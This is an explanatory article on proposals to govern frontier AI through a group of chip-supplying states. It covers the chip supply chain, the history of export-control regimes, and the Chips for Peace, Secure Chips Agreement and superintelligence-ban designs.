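# A Group of Chip-Supplying States as the Core of AI Governance

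## How AI chips are made and how supplier states control exports

A chip suppliers group is a proposed arrangement in which the states that produce advanced computer chips, or the machines and materials for making them, would agree on what to export, to whom and on what terms. Its advocates see it as a way to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train and run the most capable AI systems on many thousands of specialised processors at once, and only a few countries can design those processors, manufacture them or equip the factories that do. No such group exists for AI today, but the proposals could build on existing practice. Governments have run suppliers groups for other sensitive goods since 1950, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict some exports of chipmaking equipment.

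### From design to data centre

The term "AI chip" usually refers to only some of the chips that can run AI software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for high-end data-centre processors designed for AI work. One example is the Rubin processor from the American company NVIDIA, which is sold as part of the Vera Rubin system that went into full production in 2026. Getting the processor from design to data centre involves most of the companies and countries that would matter to a suppliers group.

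NVIDIA designs the chip and leaves production to foundries, which manufacture chips that others have designed. The Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, describes this as a "fabless" strategy. No engineer could place billions of transistors by hand, so NVIDIA's designers use electronic design automation software, which lays out the circuits and checks them for errors. The main vendors, Synopsys and Cadence, are both American. The finished design goes to the foundry as a set of files, which are used to make the masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip.

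Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, are leading makers. At the foundry, a lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, deposit new material and inspect the result, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. The foundry prints the finest layers with EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Coarser layers need only immersion DUV lithography, an older method that projects deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a film of water. ASML and Nikon, of Japan, both sell immersion DUV machines.

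Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply much of the equipment used alongside the lithography machine. Shares in all three fell by more than 18 percent after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2022, according to *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Rubin, began volume production of the Vera Rubin chips in early 2026 on its 3-nanometre process, according to Taiwanese press reports cited by TrendForce, a market research firm. ("3-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation, not the measurement of any part of the chip.) When the layers are complete, the wafer yields a batch of separate processors, called dies.

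A fast processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so that it doesn't sit idle for lack of data. HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another, right beside the processor. TrendForce names Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, both South Korean, as key suppliers of HBM4, the current generation, for Vera Rubin. The American company Micron joined them in early 2026. TrendForce reports that Micron's stack for Vera Rubin is 12 chips high, holds 36 gigabytes and moves more than 2.8 terabytes a second.

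Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory on a shared base so that they work as one unit. TSMC also does much of this work, using a family of processes called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). Packaging can limit what designers attempt. NVIDIA was rumoured to be putting four processor dies into one package for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, but TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) found that foundry plans were still based on two. Smaller Taiwanese firms also contribute. NVIDIA lists SPIL, which packages chips; Kinsus, which makes the boards beneath them; and KYEC, which tests them.

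Server builders mount the packaged chips on boards and the boards in racks, with power supplies, cooling and network links. The Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are among the largest, and American brands such as Dell and Supermicro also build Vera Rubin systems. The racks go into data centres, many owned by American cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, though buyers in Europe, the Gulf and Asia want them too.

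NVIDIA says that more than 350 factories in 30 countries contribute to Vera Rubin. A country with one assembly plant among dozens has little power to stop production, because another plant can take over the work. At other steps, there may be no replacement. Sastry and colleagues identify design, EUV lithography and fabrication as steps that a small number of actors dominate. A suppliers group would have to base its controls on steps like these.

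### What an export licence does

Export controls are legal limits on sending sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many of these goods, including AI chips, are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications.

In the United States, for example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a control list in which every entry has a classification number. An exporter finds the entry that fits its product and checks the number against a chart of countries. If the combination of product and destination requires a licence, the exporter must obtain one before shipping. The University of South Florida's *Export Controls* defines a licence as a document in which the agency authorises a particular recipient to carry out the activity described in the application. Most items under the regulations need no licence, according to the University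 of Pittsburgh's guidance for its researchers.

Whether an export needs a licence can depend on the end user, the person or organisation that will finally use the product, who may not be the firm that pays for it. An exporter may need a licence even for low-technology consumer goods if the end user is on the government's list of concern, or if the goods would support a prohibited use. It is hard to check the end users of AI chips well because a data centre's owner can rent out computing time to customers the chipmaker has never heard of.

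American export controls can still apply after the first sale. Suppose an American company sells servers to a firm in one country, and that firm later ships them to a buyer in another. The training firm Learn Export Compliance explains that the second shipment is a re-export, which American law covers because the servers came from the United States. Without a rule on re-exports, a country under controls could buy through a neighbour. Enforcing the rule still depends on what the authorities can find out about a transaction between two foreign firms. The law can also cover products made by foreign companies if American content exceeds a set share of the value, which varies by destination.

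A single government can do all this alone, but it may achieve little. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, distinguishes several purposes of control. A state can act without partners if it wants to keep its own companies out of a trade it finds objectionable, or to signal disapproval of another government. If it wants to prevent a foreign buyer from getting the good at all, other suppliers matter a great deal, because the buyer can turn to them. The controlling state's exporters then lose the sale and the buyer still gets the product. CSIS gives an example from the chip industry. When China launched Project 909 in the 1990s to develop its own semiconductors, manufacturers from Japan, the Netherlands and Germany sold it sensitive equipment before American officials had finished discussing whether to license sales by US companies.

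### Three suppliers groups

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies withheld strategic goods from the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. By the end its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom had no treaty, and the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a Cold War briefing released in 2008, calls it a "gentleman's agreement" without standing in international law. Decisions on both the lists of embargoed goods and individual sales had to be unanimous, so any member could veto another's sale. Delegates met every week in Paris to consider requests for exceptions to the embargo, according to *Multilateral Export Control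 Policy*, a chapter of the 1979 study *Technology and East-West Trade*. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device and showed that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could be put to other uses. It has 48 participating governments, including the United States, Russia and, since 2004, China. They decide by consensus, and each government applies the group's voluntary guidelines through its own laws and licensing decisions. The group's conditions of supply set it apart. A state without nuclear weapons can buy specially designed nuclear equipment only if it accepts International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards (inspection and accounting) on all its nuclear activities. It must also promise peaceful use and ask for the supplier's consent before passing anything on. In 1992 the group added a second list, for dual-use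 goods, after a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought unlisted items and used them to build listed ones.

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics and computers. It has 42 participating states, according to its *About Us* page. Russia is a member, but China and Taiwan are not. Members agree on the control lists by consensus, on what the WTO describes as a "politically binding" basis, and each decides for itself whether to allow a given export. They report certain transfers and refusals to one another every six months. CSIS judges the arrangement inadequate for advanced chips because it has no means of enforcement, includes Russia and leaves out Taiwan.

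All three groups share a basic design, which Casey traces to CoCom: an informal agreement, detailed lists that each government writes into its own law, and consensus for any change to those lists. The need for consensus makes items hard to remove. In one CoCom dispute, the United States was ready to relax controls on two electronic items that interested Britain, but France would agree only if the deal also covered three others. The United States refused, and all five items stayed under embargo, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. Adding items is just as hard, which is a serious handicap where the technology changes every year or two.

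CoCom members could veto individual sales, a much stronger power than any in the two later groups. The United States was the member most intent on a strict embargo, and it used the veto most often. Its partners noticed that it also applied for the most exceptions. It received about half of those approved between 1971 and 1978, perhaps because its companies led the world in computers and so had the most to sell. The partners had no legal duty to accept this arrangement, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy* attributes their acceptance largely to money. In 1949, American aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's entire trade with the East was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. CoCom still lasted another four decades, so this leverage cannot have been the only thing holding it together, and it ended because the Soviet threat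 had disappeared.

### Denial, safety conditions and trusted suppliers

Suppliers can organise for quite different ends, and the differences show most clearly in what a refused buyer could do to change the answer.

- A denial regime keeps a technology from named countries, whatever those countries promise. CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc is the standard example.
- A safety-conditioned regime sells to any state that meets agreed AI safety rules and refuses those that do not. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, would make access to AI chips depend on such commitments.
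- A trusted-supplier pact commits partner states to build supply chains together and buy from one another, with few or no binding export rules. Pax Silica, which the United States launched with several partners in December 2025, is an example.

A country on CoCom's target list could seek an exception for a particular machine, but no promise would take it off the list. A state outside a safety-conditioned regime could enter it by accepting rules and probably inspection. The partners in a trusted-supplier pact have not necessarily agreed to refuse anyone, so states outside it may not need to qualify for access.

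No existing regime makes access to AI chips conditional on safety rules. The nearest working model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards. Most of its members are large importers themselves and must give the same assurances as outsiders. By the group's own account, almost all the export licences its members have refused concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes, which is roughly what one would expect if members based their decisions on the safeguards conditions.

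Who may join an export-control regime is a separate question from who may buy. Casey sorts regimes by membership into "restricted" ones such as CoCom, which admit only selected states, and "conditionally open" ones such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar, which any state that accepts the criteria may apply to join. A small closed club could still sell to every country that met its safety rules, and members of an open group with neutral rules can still deny exports to particular countries. Wassenaar's founding documents do not direct it against any state, yet in 1996 Lynn Davis, then US under secretary of state for arms control, said that every participant had a national policy of keeping arms and sensitive military technology from Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and that the United States would insist on the same policy from new members.

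## The argument for governing AI through its hardware suppliers

Advocates of a safety-conditioned regime expect states to accept its rules in return for chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for states to join an international regime. The full argument has five premises:

1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, needs very large numbers of advanced chips.
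2. A few states control production steps that no outsider can replace soon.
3. Those states can define the controlled goods so that the line holds.
4. They can act together.
5. Their leverage can serve safety.

If all five premises are true, a suppliers group can be the core of an AI regime. The first four are enough for a government that only wants to keep chips from a rival, so the fifth is needed only for the claim about safety. If the first is false, the others hardly matter, because a state without access to the chips could build frontier AI anyway. The rest of this section examines the evidence on the first premise, and later sections examine the other four.

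### Four properties of computing power

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power ("compute"). Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Compute is detectable because large AI data centres take up a lot of land and use a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s (an older NVIDIA processor that analysts use as a unit of measurement) draws more than 25 megawatts. The largest sites are now approaching a gigawatt. Outsiders can often work out roughly what a site contains. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI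 computers. However, an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, and satellite images don't show which models a data centre is running.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. Each chip also has a finite capacity, so one user's work leaves less for others. But anyone can copy algorithms and data once they are public. The US government, for example, tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

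Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. They have no comparable way to measure a country's research talent. The fourth property, concentration, means only a handful of firms can perform some of the production steps.

These properties matter at different points in a transaction. Suppliers can refuse a sale because chips are excludable and buyers have few other sources, and they can write rules about chips because chips are measurable. Detectability matters more after the sale, when an inspector checks whether the buyer is keeping its promises.

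### The comparison with enriched uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment. Miners extract ore, processors turn it into yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. In AI, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model. Both sequences include a slow, expensive physical stage that governments can watch.

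The closest nuclear counterpart to a chip is a centrifuge, because chips process data as centrifuges process uranium. A data centre then corresponds to an enrichment plant. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls equipment as well as material, which makes it a better precedent than comparing chips to uranium suggests. A chip group would also have fewer suppliers to organise. Belfield reports that each dual-use good on the nuclear group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

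The comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium is weakest on harmless uses. Enriched uranium has a fairly narrow range of uses, and the level of enrichment gives inspectors a good indication of which one a state intends. An AI chip has no equivalent indicator, and the same chip could help train a dangerous model one month and translate documents or screen possible drugs the next. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI progress, finds in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the top frontier developers. An inspector who counts a country's chips therefore learns how much computing it could do, but very little about the purpose.

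States want chips for so many ordinary purposes that access to them is a valuable thing for a suppliers group to offer. But refusing a country access also hurts hospitals, universities and businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI, which makes the refusal harder to justify and gives the country more reason to look for another source.

Chips also lack the radioactivity that helps customs officers find nuclear material and lets inspectors check what it is. Another difference is that someone who knows how a bomb works still needs the material to build one, whereas a trained model is a file, and anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can skip the expensive training stage. A suppliers group could do little about a model that its developer had already released or a thief had copied.

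### How many chips frontier AI needs

The first premise rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute, data and size. Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as these inputs grow, following a power law. Each further reduction by the same proportion requires multiplying the compute again, so frontier developers keep needing much more of it.

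Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Most of this increase seems to come from higher spending, and only a small part from better chips. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. Together, these rates give compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year.

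The largest known training run as of July 2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about the H100 chip (990 trillion operations a second, with 30 percent of that capacity in use), a single chip would need about 53,000 years to complete that run, and a cluster of 100,000 would need a little over six months.

Developers can train for longer instead of using more chips, but only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worth the delay, and that frontier developers will reach this limit around 2027. After that, they will have to use more chips or accept slower growth in training compute.

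Companies' total holdings are growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers covered, used about 615,000. A state that stopped receiving chips would keep the ones it had, but within two years even a stock that was large at first could be a small fraction of a leading company's. This is the most favourable evidence for a regime that works by withholding chips.

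The argument for controlling chips applies to general-purpose models at the frontier, but some specialised systems need far less compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than any human expert. Its developers trained it with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of the compute behind models like GPT-4. If a system trained with that little compute were dangerous, controls on large quantities of chips would probably miss it.

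### Falling costs

A more serious problem is that each level of capability soon becomes cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do the same for about 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline, of five- to tenfold a year, and also finds that the cost of running frontier models has risen exponentially.

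Those figures are for running a model, but developing one of a given capability is also getting cheaper, by about threefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If that trend lasts three years, a developer could then match today's best model for about a twenty-seventh of what it cost. If frontier training costs also keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the best model at that point would cost about 43 times as much as today's. Withholding chips would still keep a country away from the frontier, but it wouldn't stop the country from building a model as capable as today's best.

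Sastry and colleagues accept this, and suggest that compute controls may affect when a capability becomes available more than whether it does. The delay can be short. Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier. In cyber capabilities, the leading open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That model, GLM-5.3, came from the Chinese company Z.ai, and China has been under American chip controls since 2022.

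How long chip controls stay useful depends on the kind of danger. If a model becomes harmful once it reaches some fixed level of ability, for example in designing a pathogen, a suppliers group can give governments time to prepare defences, but probably can't do much more. If the danger comes from having a model well ahead of everyone else's, the controls should stay useful for as long as the most advanced models remain expensive to build.

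### Training across many sites

Developers might also divide a training run among several data centres. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds this feasible but about three times as expensive, which suggests it hinders detection more than it reduces the need for chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) leaves open whether these methods can keep up with frontier training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if the methods continue to scale, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade.

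If training were distributed across many sites, a suppliers group would still know how many chips its members had sold and to whom. It would have more trouble checking any promises buyers had made about using them, because inspectors would have more sites to visit and would find less evidence at each. Distributed training therefore does more damage to a safety-conditioned regime than to a simple embargo, because the safety-conditioned regime depends on checking buyers' behaviour after the sale.

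*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports a broader objection from Mueller, who considers AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control of the infrastructure. This would be a strong objection to a regime covering every computer, but Sastry and colleagues propose to cover only specialised data-centre chips, a tiny share of all computing. Their proposal works only if suppliers can define those chips well, which is the third premise.

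### Chips for running models

A country needs chips for much more than the final training run. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Demand for inference may grow further as models work through long tasks on their own. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

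This gives a suppliers group leverage despite some of the problems above. A government might gather enough chips for one impressive model, or download someone else's, and still lack the chips to provide it to millions of people or run large numbers of AI agents. It would also have less compute for the experiments that lead to the next model. But Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips. Export controls can limit the scale on which a country uses AI, but they are a poor defence against a small group misusing one copy.

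### Dean Ball's objection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that frontier AI requires frontier compute and thinks American export controls had worked reasonably well against China up to that point. His main worry is that the controls give China an incentive to build its own chip industry, and that further controls add to it. He calls an alternative computing ecosystem "an inevitable outcome" and thinks compute governance would then no longer work as a tool of foreign policy.

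Ball also does not expect the controls to prevent China from developing frontier models in the meantime, and he cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's v3 and r1 models as partial evidence. He says leading supporters of the controls tend to agree, and defend them as a way to deny China the economy-wide benefits of AI. Ball finds this sensible, but he argues that if frontier AI is a weapon, the policy is unlikely to stop an adversary from getting it.

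He also points out that controls tend to spread. American controls first covered a narrow range of products for China. After smuggling and other workarounds, they grew within about two years into a framework for regulating advanced chips worldwide. Later trade data support his concern about smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

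Finally, Ball thinks compute governance is unsuitable for domestic regulation, because it would make no sense for a government to deny compute to its own economy. One answer, from Belfield, is that a government could let compliant companies accumulate chips and deny them only to companies that reject oversight.

The best reply to the main objection is that even if a Chinese alternative is inevitable, a suppliers group could be useful for as long as that alternative remains far behind. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total compute as NVIDIA and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known. But some of the constraints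 are loosening. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build, by which time much of the leverage could be gone.

A second reply is that Ball is describing a regime that denies China chips whatever it promises, which gives China an especially strong reason to replace foreign chips. A regime that supplied chips on safety conditions would at least give it another option. China might still prefer independence, since suppliers could change their conditions later and it has already invested heavily in its own industry. Conditional supply should appeal more to the many countries that want AI chips and have no realistic prospect of making them.

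## Proposals that tie chip supply to AI safety rules

Several authors have set out what a country would have to do to buy chips under a regime that ties supply to safety rules. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a bargain between a core of democracies and other states willing to accept their rules. Belfield, in a paper written two months later but posted only in July 2025, models a Secure Chips Agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to use control of chips to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

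Any such proposal must specify who belongs to the group, what the members withhold and from whom, what a buyer must do to qualify, who checks compliance, and what happens to a state that breaks the rules.

### Chips for Peace

The name "Chips for Peace" refers to "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower committed the United States to promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting its dangers. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI within their own borders, sharing its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and coordinating to keep outsiders from undermining the first two commitments. O'Keefe intends the commitments to support one another. Poor countries that pass costly safety laws would get a share of AI's benefits in return, and rich countries would have less reason to fear that developers will move somewhere without such laws.

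The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe would form the core, because together they account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the whole package.

The safety rules would apply only to models with dangerous capabilities. Members would test frontier models for such capabilities before deployment, and each state could regulate models without them as it liked. Clear rules would determine whether and how a developer could deploy a dangerous model, though O'Keefe expects ordinary technical safeguards and law enforcement to be enough in many cases. Governments would find the developers by monitoring which companies use the most cloud computing. This approach partly solves the problem that AI chips have many harmless uses, since it would barely affect a hospital or a bank. But the rules' effectiveness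 would depend on the quality of the tests, and the content of the standards is still undecided.

O'Keefe wants recipient countries to say which shared benefits they would find attractive. The options include subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, and cash. The offer has to be generous, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. It also has to allow for recipients changing their minds. A country that has received chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them, whereas the supplier can cut off a country that uses a model in someone else's data centre. Remote access is therefore safer for the agreement, but probably less attractive to a government that wants its own AI industry.

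Members would withhold AI chips and the inputs for making them, and might later also withhold large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. Controls on cloud computing matter because a state that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them. O'Keefe expects the arrangement to look at first like a new CoCom and to grow out of existing coordination on chip exports between the United States and its allies. The allies would have a reason to formalize it, since agreed procedures could restrain the stronger members from acting alone.

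O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly, so under this proposal a central organisation would publish harmonised standards and each member would write them into its own law. One model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and has its members assess one another's compliance. Experts from the central organisation would also carry out inspections or evaluations, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. The most influential members would back this up by using intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy to find and correct lapses.

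A member that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. This threat is serious for a country that only buys chips but much weaker for a supplier, because expelling the Netherlands would leave the group without the only maker of EUV machines, and expelling the United States would leave it without NVIDIA. The group therefore probably couldn't use this sanction against its core states, whose compliance would have to rest on peer pressure and a shared fear of the risks.

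O'Keefe raises several doubts about the plan. Nobody knows whether states can monitor and enforce such an agreement at an acceptable cost, and nuclear inspectors took decades to develop their methods. The plan probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that thinks its security depends on AI might regulate its national champions leniently or build frontier systems itself, and rules would be harder to enforce on a government's own projects than on a company's. Multilateral arms control has also long had funding problems.

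The hardest question is whether to include China. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members, but concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement unless China joined. The plan depends on the core's power to exclude others, so the question becomes more urgent as that power declines.

*Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a law student's response in the Harvard JOLT Digest, supports the plan but asks what the United States would gain from sharing its best technology. Less-developed states might take the technology and contribute nothing, or in the worst case use it against the United States or its allies. Its answer is that if the United States doesn't make the first offer, China or another country could make a similar one and build its own alliance around it.

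The response also proposes that the agreement include countries that are not fully like-minded but could become technologically independent. Leaving them out could produce rival coalitions and a new cold war. Including them makes sense if the suppliers' leverage is temporary, because it brings in the states most likely to escape that leverage while they still have a reason to bargain. But it fits badly with a new CoCom. The obvious candidate is China, the main target of existing chip controls, and Harvard JOLT Digest also presents the plan as a way to get ahead of China.

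### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would write safeguards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and help countries gain access to the technology. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, supplier states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The nuclear regime has the same two parts. The IAEA was founded in 1957, and about a decade later the Non-Proliferation Treaty added a rule against exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

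To qualify, a country would need a working law on frontier AI. In Belfield's account of how such laws might develop, companies would have to notify the government before a frontier training run and eventually submit a risk assessment, or even wait for approval. They would protect the model against theft, report on the use of their largest data centres and accept audits. Independent testers would examine the model before release. When Belfield wrote, the usual threshold for such scrutiny was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, which most developers would never reach.

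The agency would monitor companies and data centres, and might in time inspect them itself. Belfield contrasts this with bodies such as FATF, which judge whether a country as a whole has adequate rules. Under Belfield's plan, foreign officials could eventually inspect data centres in a country that buys chips, whereas under peer review of the kind O'Keefe describes they would mostly assess its laws and regulators.

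Separating the agency from the suppliers should make it harder for one supplier to refuse a sale for political reasons and claim it did so for safety. The agency still wouldn't be neutral. Belfield thinks the most likely version would consist of American allies and exclude China, because of general hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. A buyer who was refused chips would therefore appeal to much the same governments that had refused it.

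The agreement needs active participation from only a few suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects them to take part because they will have their own frontier AI laws and won't want another country to undercut them. He calls a state that offered developers plenty of chips and no rules a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and asks why the suppliers would sell chips to a place that made them less safe and less competitive.

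He sets out four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry. At a minimum, Belfield thinks six companies would be enough to start it: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If chips disappear, the last recorded holder has to answer for them. Auditors check at random, which should be enough because a frontier data centre needs so many chips that a large diversion would be likely to show up.
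3. New chips carry security features. One of them checks location by sending the chip a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply, which takes longer if the chip is farther away than it should be. Another limits the speed of connections between chips, so that a buyer cannot join them into a large training cluster. A third makes the chip slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving a signed approval.
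4. Suppliers withhold advanced chips from states outside the agency's system.

Safety conditions on buyers appear only in the last phase. The first three phases would improve almost any export control, including one meant only to deny chips to China. So a country could spend years under closer tracking before anyone offered it a way to qualify.

The list of six companies is also out of date, as it omits SpaceXAI, which owns the largest known AI data centre. NVIDIA's reports would still record the first sale of its chips to such a company, but the registry would not include later transfers unless the buyer reported them too. The principle still holds because chip production remains concentrated, but the number of companies that would have to report is growing.

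Belfield concedes three risks. The first, which also worries Ball, is that controls encourage smuggling and rival chip industries. Controls also reward the search for algorithms that need fewer chips. Belfield replies that existing export controls already create these incentives, that smuggling has been fairly small, and that self-sufficiency is years if not decades away. The claim about smuggling looks weaker now, because Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably reached China illegally by 2025. Even 100,000 would be enough for a frontier training run if one developer had them all.

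The second risk is resentment. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty object that it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not, and a chip agreement would draw the same complaint. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent it. He gives no specific answer, though a country could qualify under a chip agreement by changing its laws, whereas the treaty gives a state without nuclear weapons no way to become a recognised nuclear power.

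The third objection is that China could see the agreement as another hostile act. Belfield thinks this would not be completely fair, because the agreement would give China a way to qualify, unlike the controls in force when he wrote. His more general reply, which underlies all three, is that worldwide chip controls have support from both American parties and will continue whatever happens to his proposal. If so, his proposal should be compared with those controls, not with free trade. But American policy has been less steady than he expected. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an article on the governance of open models, cites a US rule that tied access to the chip market to verifiable compliance. Washington withdrew that rule in May 2025.

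### Chip supply under a ban on superintelligence

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge from the start through an Executive Council, to which they could add other members. A technical body would run the system day to day. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing. Similarly, it accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, although it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

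The conditions are far stricter than in the other two designs. No member could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of the amount used to train Grok 4. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The threshold is 16 because that many chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Members would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, since either could let a developer do more with less computing power.

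Under these rules, a buyer gets chips mainly to run existing models, but can also use them for small training projects and any exceptions the technical body allows, for instance in medicine. Membership also offers some protection from the other members, who could act against a state that held unmonitored chips.

The draft is the most specific of the three about sales. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, with the technical body tracking each transfer, and would normally refuse to sell them to anyone else. Even a sale of chipmaking equipment between two members would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave. The draft is stricter about equipment because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Without this rule, a country could join, build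 a chip industry with imported machines, and withdraw. Neither O'Keefe nor Belfield deals with this case in detail, and any suppliers group would have to.

Supplier states would have duties under the draft but not necessarily much power. Inspectors would monitor memory and processor production, packaging, testing and assembly, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also limit how many chips were produced worldwide each year. The Netherlands, Japan or South Korea might win seats on the Council because of their leverage, but the draft doesn't guarantee them. These states might well object to giving Washington and Beijing a veto over their exports.

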